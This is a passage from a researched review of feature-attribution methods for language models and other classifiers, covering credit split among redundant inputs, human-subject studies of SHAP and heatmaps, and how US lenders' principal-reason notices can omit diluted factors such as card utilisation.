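Words that work in combination cause a different problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the sentiment score is +1 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them and 0 with neither. Each word subtracts 1 when added first and adds 2 when added second, so each gets +0.5 on average. A reader would be puzzled to see "fails" highlighted as praise, although the +0.5 is correct.

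### Fitting a simpler model to the removals

A long prompt has too many sets of words to test them all, so researchers often assign credit to whole sentences or retrieved documents instead. This hides how credit is divided among the words in each sentence, but repeated sentences still share credit.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to a limited number of runs, as LIME does. It removes random sets of sentences from the input and fits a linear model with a lasso penalty to the results. Each sentence's score is its weight in the linear model. The method assumes that only a few sentences matter and that their effects add up.

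*Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each. The median conversation therefore has more weights to estimate than runs, so many sets of weights fit equally well. The lasso penalty favours sets with mostly zero weights, so a short list of influential sentences may partly reflect the penalty.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose several sentences state the same fact, any one of them is enough, and the researcher removes each sentence half the time. With unlimited runs and no penalty, a sentence's weight would be the average effect of including it. Including it matters only when all the other copies are missing.

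| Sentences stating the fact | Shapley value of each | Linear surrogate's weight for each | Effect of removing one from the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0 |

When the input states the deciding fact ten times, the answer changes only if all ten copies are removed, which happens in one of the 1,024 possible sets of removals. There is a 94% chance that 64 random runs would include no such case, and the fact that determined the answer would then look irrelevant.

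### Searching for combinations

Scores for single passages can't show that one passage could replace another, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) points out. SPEX therefore also looks for combinations. Its surrogate has the form

output ≈ Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of words in k that are present)

where k is a set of words and F(k) is the strength of its effect. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few sets matter and that most of these contain fewer than five words. They choose which words to hide using an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of changes in the output reveals the important sets without a search through all of them.

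On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effect of removing words at random up to 20% better than single-feature scores did. It can also explain mistakes that a ranked list of words doesn't. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

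SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced *ProxySPEX*, which cuts this roughly tenfold by assuming that important combinations contain smaller important combinations. They fit boosted trees to the model's outputs, because trees find such nested effects easily, and extract the combinations from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe the trees' predictions for movie reviews and image captions. On average, the method predicted the effects of removing features about 15% to 25% better than a lasso, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does less well when the important combinations aren't nested.

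They measure prediction with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average output. They note that SHAP had an R² below zero in the earlier SPEX tests. This can happen even when SHAP calculates its scores correctly. In the ten-copy example, the correct Shapley values have an R² of about −280, because they predict, for instance, an output of 0.5 when half of the copies are missing, while the true output is still 1.

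The ten copies would also violate SPEX's assumption that a small set of combinations accounts for the output, because writing that output in SPEX's form takes 1,023 equally weak terms. These methods are better suited to two interchangeable sentences than to a fact repeated throughout a document.

### Newer methods

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, a method that relies less on such assumptions. It also fits trees, but then estimates their errors and corrects for them. The corrected scores would be exact if the method evaluated every set of features. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX. This is mainly error in the interaction scores, not in predictions of what happens when features are removed. For combinations of features, Thies and colleagues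 recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, so on a long text the result depends largely on how well the trees fit.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate how the output would change if each token were removed on its own. Instead of sparsity, they assume stability, which roughly means that the more complicated effects of partly suppressing tokens fade quickly. If that holds, the number of runs depends on how much error the user accepts but not on the length of the prompt. They prove that the estimates stay within a fixed multiple of that error with 99% probability, and report accurate estimates for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. But measuring the effect of removing each token on its own has the same weakness as LOCO. In the shop passage, even a perfect estimate would give no credit to either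 statement of the closing time.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, want repeated text to get no extra credit, since repetition can make one source look like several that agree. Their method, RISE, scores each passage by the information it adds to all the others. In their example of someone asking for directions to a café, the first person to answer should get the credit, and a second person who repeats the answer should get almost none. But when one passage is an exact copy of another, RISE gives both the original and the copy zero. Adding a copy therefore removes any positive score the original had, which contradicts their proposition that adding redundant text leaves the existing scores unchanged.

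### Comparing highlights with random words

The usual removal tests also apply to text, but their raw scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well random words would do. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, supply that comparison. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with only those tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

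In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention than the explanation's set, and chance level is 50%.

They tested seven language models, with attention and gradients as the attribution methods, and removed the remaining tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with text from other examples. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same attention highlights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion, much better than random, and 42.6% with replacement, slightly worse than random.

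That gap is an extreme case. Across the short-text tests of attention, the median gap was 1.7 points, and for Qwen on the same task the two win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long movie reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both win rates and treating a large gap as a sign that the result depends on the test.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method did worse than chance, which the paper calls anti-faithfulness. Only two of the 18 win rates were below 40%, so most of these explanations were closer to uninformative than to systematically wrong. The wording of the prompt also mattered. For GPT-2 on short movie reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73% across five prompts. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the tests didn't include SHAP, so the exact figures may not carry over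 to larger models or other methods.

### Tests that reward larger scores

Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, rather than using a cut-off such as the top 20%. A word that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favors methods with larger average scores, because more of the text remains.

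When Huang and Chan tested a Llama model on movie reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most of the real methods kept about 20 or fewer. On the original sufficiency measure, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132. The only real method that did better was Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which got 0.138 and kept 62 words. The other methods got between 0.032 and 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 keep 53% of the words. With α = ½ they become 0.5 and 0.9, which keep 70%. The ranking of the words by score doesn't change.

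After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models tested, but they still beat three of the eight methods on comprehensiveness for one model and two for the other. Grad-ELLM still came first on comprehensiveness, but not on sufficiency. Attribution methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs the surrounding context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

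This affects tools that people use to choose an explanation method. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents software that ranks methods partly by uncorrected scores of this kind. In its case study on movie reviews, DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, ranked as the most faithful, particularly on those scores. The ranking might change if every method kept the same number of words.

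### Which repetition gets the credit?

When several parts of a text support the same answer, an attribution method may favour one because of where it appears. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, first tested this on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over thousands of sequences the top-scoring token should have appeared equally often in every position. With some models, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. The bias score is 0 when the top-scoring token is equally common in every position. For sequences of commas and full stops, the plain gradient scored 0.66 on ModernBERT, a recent text classifier, while LIME scored 0.07 and a version of SHAP 0.26.

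A model trained on random labels might still learn to weight some positions more heavily than others, so part of this bias could come from the model. But the methods were explaining the same models, so at least some of the difference between their results must come from the methods.

They then trained classifiers to detect statements about cause and effect. Each positive example had three causal sentences, and the data included them in all six orders. If position made no difference, the top-scoring word would fall in each position a third of the time. For BERT, an older classifier, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence. For ModernBERT, LIME showed almost no bias on the positive examples (0.01), but SHAP showed more (0.11). These biases are fairly small, and the classifiers are much smaller than current language models. Still, when three sentences make a similar point, which one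 gets highlighted can depend partly on their order and on the attribution method.

### Reading highlighted text

An unhighlighted sentence may have been enough to produce the answer. If ten retrieved documents contain the same error, each may get a faint highlight or none, while an incidental detail that appears only once stands out. A user who removes the brightest passage and gets the same answer can't conclude that the model didn't use it, because another passage may say the same thing. Removing every passage that makes the same claim is a better check. If the answer still doesn't change, the model may have learned it in training or inferred it from the remaining text.

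Trusting highlights because they look sensible is also risky. On the sentence-inference task, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with how closely the highlights matched the words people had marked as important. For the three models they checked, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value.

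## What do people understand from feature attributions?

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with a model, but they don't measure whether readers learn how the model behaves. To measure that, researchers run experiments with people. In a common one, called forward simulation, people study a model's explanations and then try to predict its outputs.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to test how much an explanation's correctness matters to its readers. They invented the classifier, so they knew the right explanation for every case. Their 200 participants saw wiggly curves, each with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) covering 15% of its length. A heatmap highlighted part of each curve. For one group, the highlight matched the peak or valley exactly. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways until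 only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 new curves. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
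| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% is inconclusive, because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, partly because going from 70% to 55% made so little difference. They could rule out a further loss of ten points between those two levels, but ten points below 54.4% is worse than guessing, so accuracy may already have been too close to chance to fall much further.

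The results for the correct explanations are more worrying. The 69% average includes both 23 people who got at least 16 of the 20 curves right and others who did little better than chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the peaks and valleys. Nine described some other pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or they may have found the shape hard to describe.

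People also judged their own understanding poorly. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was still 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although nobody in those two groups got more than 75% of the curves right.

The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps helped. It was also an easy case in one respect, because the credit always fell on a single short stretch of the curve.

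### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that even among data scientists, many misread SHAP. The researchers began by asking six practitioners about common problems in their work. One of these problems was that importance is diluted when it is split among redundant features.

The researchers then planted this and other problems in a census dataset and watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that users can inspect each one directly. The data recorded education twice, once as a category and once as a number. Only 3 of the 11 noticed anything odd about this, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. This is fairly direct evidence that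 people overlook redundancy, but the group was small and the count combines SHAP and GAM users.

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six planted problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one of the problems, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. One participant saw the spike, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and concluded that it "makes sense".

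A survey of 197 data scientists produced similar results. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured on a chart for one prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a global chart. About half didn't understand these charts at all. For some participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top. This made people less confident in the model, but it didn't significantly change how reasonable they found the explanation or how ready they thought the model was for use. Overall, about two thirds rated the model as ready.

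Part of the reason was the tools' reputation. One of the 11 data scientists reasoned that a publicly available tool like SHAP "must be doing something right". People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, and with less mental effort.

People can also use charts to confirm what they already believe. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson with a corporate data-science team, whose managers judged a model useful because some of its top features matched their business intuition. When other features didn't match, a data scientist replied that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know. So both the expected and the unexpected features counted in the model's favour.

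### More features on the screen

A diffuse attribution gives people a long list to read. The best evidence on long lists comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Only some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as the dollars it added for each bathroom. For typical apartments, every version gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

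People predicted the model's output best when the model had two features and they could see its coefficients. But in the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients also stayed closer to a bad price than people who couldn't. The price was for an apartment the researchers made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom.

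Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the coefficients overloaded them with information. Their last experiment supports this, because the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out unusual apartments. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst at predicting the model's output, following its good advice and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so it deserves less weight.

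These results probably understate how hard diffuse credit is to understand. Both models had the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and the six extra features didn't change the rounded price of a typical apartment, so a reader could have ignored them with almost no loss. In a diffuse attribution, the many weak features together hold most of the credit, so the reader can't safely ignore them.

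Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, varied the length of the list more finely, from 1 bar to 19, and found no sign that it mattered. Their 796 participants had a different task. They saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices in New York, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and had to pick the more accurate model. Some participants got a "placebo", a chart of random scores. These are the percentages of correct choices:

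| Explanation | 27 features | 19 features |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 69.5% | 52.6% |
| Lasso | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Ridge regression | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Random scores | 60.2% | 49.5% |

Random scores contain no information, so 60.2% is higher than the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who had no other information to use chose the model with the smaller error on the screen. That strategy was right in six of the ten examples with 27 features, and in five of the ten with 19. SHAP's 69.5% with 27 features should therefore be compared with about 60%, not 50%. SHAP still seems to have helped with 27 features, but hardly at all with 19.

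The lack of an effect from the number of bars is consistent with the apartment experiments. Predicting a price requires adding up the contributions, while choosing between two models may take only a glance at the top few bars. Showing more bars also changes only how much of the credit people see, not how it is spread.

The ridge and lasso rows come closer to testing the effect of spread, because ridge regression spreads weight more evenly than the lasso. People did worse with ridge than with the lasso on the larger set of features and slightly better on the smaller one. However, the two methods also produce different models, so we can't tell from the table whether spreading the credit caused these differences.

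### Judging whether a prediction is right

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. They asked 102 students to decide whether a model was right to predict that someone earned more than $50,000. The students judged each case first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not significant, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than five points in either direction. A second experiment brought the total to 159 participants, and again SHAP made no significant difference.

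The model had only five features, so a long list of features can't be to blame. The students' written reflections suggest another reason. When a chart matched their intuition, they took it as evidence that the prediction was right, and when it didn't, they adjusted the model's confidence score. But a SHAP chart only shows what moved the prediction, and a prediction can be wrong even when the reasons behind it look sensible.

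Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that the benefit of attribution heatmaps depends on the task. They asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. On ordinary photos from ImageNet, a large image collection, the classifier alone was right about 81% of the time. People who saw its confidence score reached 85%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 89%. On photos of dog breeds, the classifier alone scored 81%, and people who reviewed its labels did worse than that with or without heatmaps.

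Even the improvement on ImageNet is weak evidence of faithfulness. One of the three heatmaps came from a program that highlights whatever object stands out in a photo, without considering the classifier, and people who saw it also did better than the classifier alone. When the test included images that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, seeing three similar training photos helped people more than any of the heatmaps did, although the advantage over one of them was not significant.

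Nguyen and colleagues planned to include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but dropped both after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, likewise picked the two methods with the simplest heatmaps, judged by noise and number of highlighted regions. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but they leave out the scattered heatmaps that people would find hardest to read. The published results therefore probably make attribution methods as a group look better than they are.

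Im and colleagues tested people with machine learning experience and included an "oracle" heatmap designed to reveal the answer. Participants had to say which of two models was more likely to classify a photo correctly. They were right 68% of the time without explanations and 76% with the oracle, which was not a significant difference. Judging from the percentages, each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

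When participants described the models, 42% of those with the oracle mentioned the main difference, that one model mistook other vehicles for buses and trains. Only 17% of those without explanations did. In a second task, about whether blurring part of a photo would change a model's answer, explanations seemed to make people less likely to notice a simple pattern. If the model detected no bus or train in the original, it detected none in the blurred copy either. Five sixths of the people without explanations described this pattern, compared with an eighth of those with real heatmaps. The groups were too small to prove much, but the result resembles the overlooked bathrooms, in that people seemed to study the explanation and miss something obvious.

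### Explanations that helped

Some results are more encouraging. Weerts and colleagues cite an earlier forward-simulation experiment in which SHAP significantly improved people's predictions, and Baer and colleagues mention several studies in which explanations made people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly which explanations help people and with what. Its 173 participants worked with models that tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people can do only slightly better than chance. Participants first guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the hotel. They saw explanations during practice but not in the test.

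| Model | Explanation during practice | Average fall in the model's confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | None | 5.9 points |
| Linear model | Its word weights | 8.9 points |
| BERT | None | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 6.1 points |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 10.4 points |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitation | 14.9 points |
| BERT | The same, plus a list of cue words | 23.6 points |

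The weights helped people manipulate the linear model. For BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients made a significant difference in the test. The best explanation came from a separate linear model that the researchers had trained to copy BERT's answers. It agreed with BERT on only 88% of a large set of reviews, but it gave people the same 20 typical words for each class every time. LIME and Integrated Gradients highlighted different words in each review, so people had to work out the general pattern themselves.

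None of these explanations significantly improved people's guesses about the model's answer. Arora and colleagues reasonably suggest that someone may learn a few of the words a model responds to without learning how all the words combine. When credit is spread over many features, knowing the top few can be enough to nudge the output, but predicting it requires knowing the rest as well.

### Treating features as separate causes

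Bar charts of feature attributions are easy to read, which may be part of why they mislead. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people with no technical background and showed them mock-ups of twelve kinds of explanation. All 32 found feature attributions intuitive, but some assumed that the features were causes or that each one acted independently of the others, especially when they wanted to improve their own result.

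One participant saw that body weight ranked above exercise in a prediction of diabetes risk and decided to change what she ate instead of going to the gym every day. Another saw a high score for blood sugar and a low one for calorie intake, and would "rather just focus on blood sugar", as if the two were unrelated. Neither conclusion follows from the scores, as the theorems on local behaviour and the breakfast example show.

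Dilution could reverse this kind of advice. If the diabetes chart had also listed waist size and body mass index, it might have split the credit among the three measurements and left exercise at the top. The first participant would then have had the same reason to go to the gym and leave her diet alone.

A few participants also asked for a cut-off that would hide features with low scores, which would make most charts easier to read. But for the lender's applicant with 81 features, a cut-off at 5% of the credit would hide everything except income, which has a fifth of the credit.

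### Why people look for one cause

People look for short explanations in everyday life too. Kumar and colleagues draw on Miller's 2019 review of social science research, which found that people's explanations are contrastive (people ask why one thing happened instead of another) and selective (people mention only a few of the causes).

SHAP contrasts a prediction with the model's average output, but a rejected applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down instead of approving her. If a yes-or-no model approves 40% of applicants, its average output is 0.4, which no applicant gets.

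The selective side of explanation conflicts more directly with splitting the credit. Kumar and colleagues use an example Miller took from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. Asked why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, people should prefer to mention the temperature, because long wings are impossible without it, while either mutation would do. On this view, temperature is the better answer even if we know which mutation the beetle has. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the credit between the temperature and the mutations conflicts with this way of explaining.

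Working out the scores shows when the conflict matters. Let long wings count as 1 and short wings as 0, and treat anything unknown as absent:

| What the data record about the beetle | Temperature | Each mutation it has |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature reading, both mutations | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| One temperature reading, one mutation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Four readings of the same temperature, both mutations | 1/12 per reading | 1/3 |

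In the first row, the glove market again, a reader who looks only at the top bar gets the answer Lipton would prefer. In the second row, temperature and the mutation tie. In the third row, any one of the four readings reveals the temperature, so they share its credit, and each mutation scores four times as much as any reading. A reader looking for the main cause would now name a mutation, although the beetle would have long wings without that mutation.

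Picking one cause is often harmless, and people could hardly manage without doing it. It becomes a problem when they pick from attribution scores in which credit is split among redundant features.

That harm is still an inference from two separate findings, that duplicates split the credit and that people concentrate on a few causes. Kaur and colleagues planted one redundant feature, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed the number of features in the model, and Dinu and colleagues changed the number of bars. None of them kept the model's behaviour fixed and varied only how thinly the credit was spread. A simple experiment could do this with the beetle example. Half of the participants would see a chart with one temperature reading and half would see a chart with four, and both groups would be asked which single change would have kept the wings short.

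## What happens when a lender must name its main reasons?

A U.S. lender that turns down an applicant must give its reasons, usually as a short list. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Scope of prohibition*, entitles applicants to the specific reasons for any "adverse action". Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit, and refusing to lend on substantially the terms requested.

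Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation.)

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful". That limit is advice, but the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, and the reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. A lender can easily fit every principal reason into a list of four when a few features hold most of the credit, but this is hard when sixty features each lowered the score a little.

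### Is there special guidance for complex models?

Until May 2025, two CFPB circulars guided lenders on how to explain their decisions. The first (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The second (CFPB, 2023) told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the listed reasons didn't accurately describe the decision.

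The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the compliance burden, and that it is cutting back enforcement. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". According to the NCLC (2025), a consumer-law group, the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, and lawyers can still use them in court.

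The duty to give reasons remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. The bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the three major changes concern disparate-impact claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The commentary on reasons was still in place in August 2026.

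### How can a lender get from scores to reasons?

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

Both methods fit a scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. For such a model, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as marginal Shapley values, since each feature's score is its points minus the average points. The other comparison is the same calculation with barely approved applicants as the baseline. The choice can change the main reason:

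| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average for the barely approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 23 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 10 | 14 | 19 |

This applicant falls 12 points short on income and 4 on inquiries compared with everyone, but 3 and 9 compared with people who only just passed. The second comparison seems closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

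A boosted tree model has no separate points for each factor, because its features have joint effects. SHAP divides these effects among the features, so a lender can rank the features that lowered the score and describe the top four in sentences. It is less clear when the result is "substantially similar" to the result of a method designed for separate points.

### A list of four that leaves out the largest reason

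Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a score of 0.75 and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.52. One applicant scores 0.33, 0.42 below average. Five of the model's features measure card utilisation, the share of her credit-card limits that she is using. They might include this month's figure, the six-month average and the highest figure on any one card.

| Feature | Score |
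|---|---|
| Recent inquiries | −0.07 |
| Length of employment | −0.05 |
| Length of residence | −0.05 |
| Loan amount | −0.05 |
| Each of five card-utilisation variables | −0.04 |

The four lowest scores are for inquiries, employment, residence and loan amount, which together account for 0.22 of the shortfall. A list of these four omits utilisation, which accounts for the other 0.20. All the scores can be correct, and the ranking follows from them, but the applicant would not learn that her card balances account for nearly half of the shortfall.

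The omission could hurt her. Suppose the model adds up the nine effects. If she paid down her cards enough to bring all five variables to average, her score would rise to 0.53 and she would get the loan. Otherwise, she would have to bring all four listed factors to average, because changing only the three with the largest effects would raise her score to just 0.50.

Adding up related scores before ranking them gives a very different list:

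| Reason | Score |
|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −0.20 |
| Recent inquiries | −0.07 |
| Length of employment | −0.05 |
| Length of residence | −0.05 |
| Loan amount | −0.05 |

The first four reasons now account for 0.37 of the 0.42 shortfall. The last three of the five are tied, so cutting the list at four would drop one of them arbitrarily. Since four isn't a legal limit, the lender could list all five and account for the whole shortfall.

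The sample forms could make the omission more likely. The main checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a box for recent inquiries but none for card utilisation. Ticking the closest available box doesn't satisfy the rule, and a lender whose common reasons aren't on the form should add them, but it can add utilisation only if it notices that utilisation was a reason.

When a lender uses a credit score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if inquiries are one of them. If the scores above came from a credit bureau's model, the fifth place would go to one of the utilisation variables, which would still make utilisation look like the least important reason. Under the commentary, disclosing these key factors doesn't replace the lender's own statement of reasons.

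### Who decides what counts as one reason?

In practice, the lender decides how to group variables, because Regulation B has no rule for it. The closest guidance, in Appendix C, is that a lender that considers bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should treat them separately and disclose them as appropriate.

This passage is mainly about inaccurate labels. A lender that looks only at bank references, for example, must not write "insufficient credit references". Someone could read the passage as an objection to grouping the five utilisation variables, since the model scores each one separately, but "card utilisation" accurately describes all five. "Credit history" would not distinguish utilisation from inquiries. Grouping also seems closer to the purpose of the rule against leaving out a principal reason, but that rule can't settle the matter, because utilisation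 is a principal reason only if the five variables count as one factor.

A lender that chooses its own groups could use them to push an awkward reason down the list, or off it, without changing any scores. For example, if this lender combined employment and residence into "stability", with a score of −0.10, inquiries would fall to third place behind utilisation and stability. Fixing the groups before scoring any applicants would make it harder to move reasons this way.

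### Removing correlated features from the model

A lender can also reduce redundancy among its features before it has to give any reasons. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained XGBoost on LendingClub loans with 87 features, ranked the features by SHAP, and used the top ones to train simpler models that people can inspect directly. One of these, the Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up a separate curve for each feature. Using more than ten features brought no substantial improvement.

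A model like this suits the commentary's methods well, because every factor again has its own points. But even the ten top-ranked features describe only eight different facts about a borrower. Two of them record the purpose of the loan and two record home ownership, because the researchers had split each of these questions into several yes-or-no columns.

Schwartz and colleagues recognise that SHAP may split importance among correlated features, or give one of a pair a positive score and the other a negative one. They therefore removed the lower-ranked feature of each highly correlated pair among the top 25, unless it was in the top ten. Predictions improved very slightly. For the Explainable Boosting Machine, a standard measure of how well the model separates good loans from bad rose from 0.6720 to 0.6725, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

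This procedure selects features for a model, and it wouldn't reliably fix a list of reasons. If the global ranking looked like the one for our applicant, all five utilisation variables would be in the top ten, so the procedure would keep them. Deleting four of them from the list without retraining wouldn't help, because the fifth would still score −0.04. Retraining without the four could help, since the remaining variable would probably take over most of their effect and move to the top.

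### Would a retrained model give the same reasons?

Caraker and colleagues apply their result on unstable rankings to these notices. They describe a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which they say typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. They write that over 20 retrainings with different seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. They conclude that the notice would depend on the randomness of training.

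The example is weaker than it sounds because it describes only what can happen, and the paper's own LendingClub test found no unstable correlated pairs. The paper's scores are also global, whereas a notice must give the reasons for one decision. If both features are among the four listed reasons, swapping them changes only their order.

Instability matters more when it changes which features appear on the notice. Suppose retraining produced a model that used only one of the five utilisation variables, with a score of −0.20. Utilisation would go from missing to first on the notice, even though the applicant and her total score were the same. Averaging the scores of several such models could split the credit again and remove utilisation from the notice. The averaged list could also name a variable that the lender's actual model ignores, which would conflict with the requirement to describe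 the factors actually scored.

### Do the reasons tell applicants what to change?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that even when a lender correctly names the main reasons for a decision, they often don't tell the applicant what to do about it. A feature may not correspond to any action the applicant can take, and an action that improves one feature can worsen another. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but resets her length of employment.

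Under the commentary, a US lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant told only "loan amount" might not know whether to ask for more or less, let alone how much.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to give them a way to correct errors. Our applicant would see her five utilisation figures and could dispute a wrong one, but the full list of data wouldn't show her which parts of it mattered.

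### Explanations under European law

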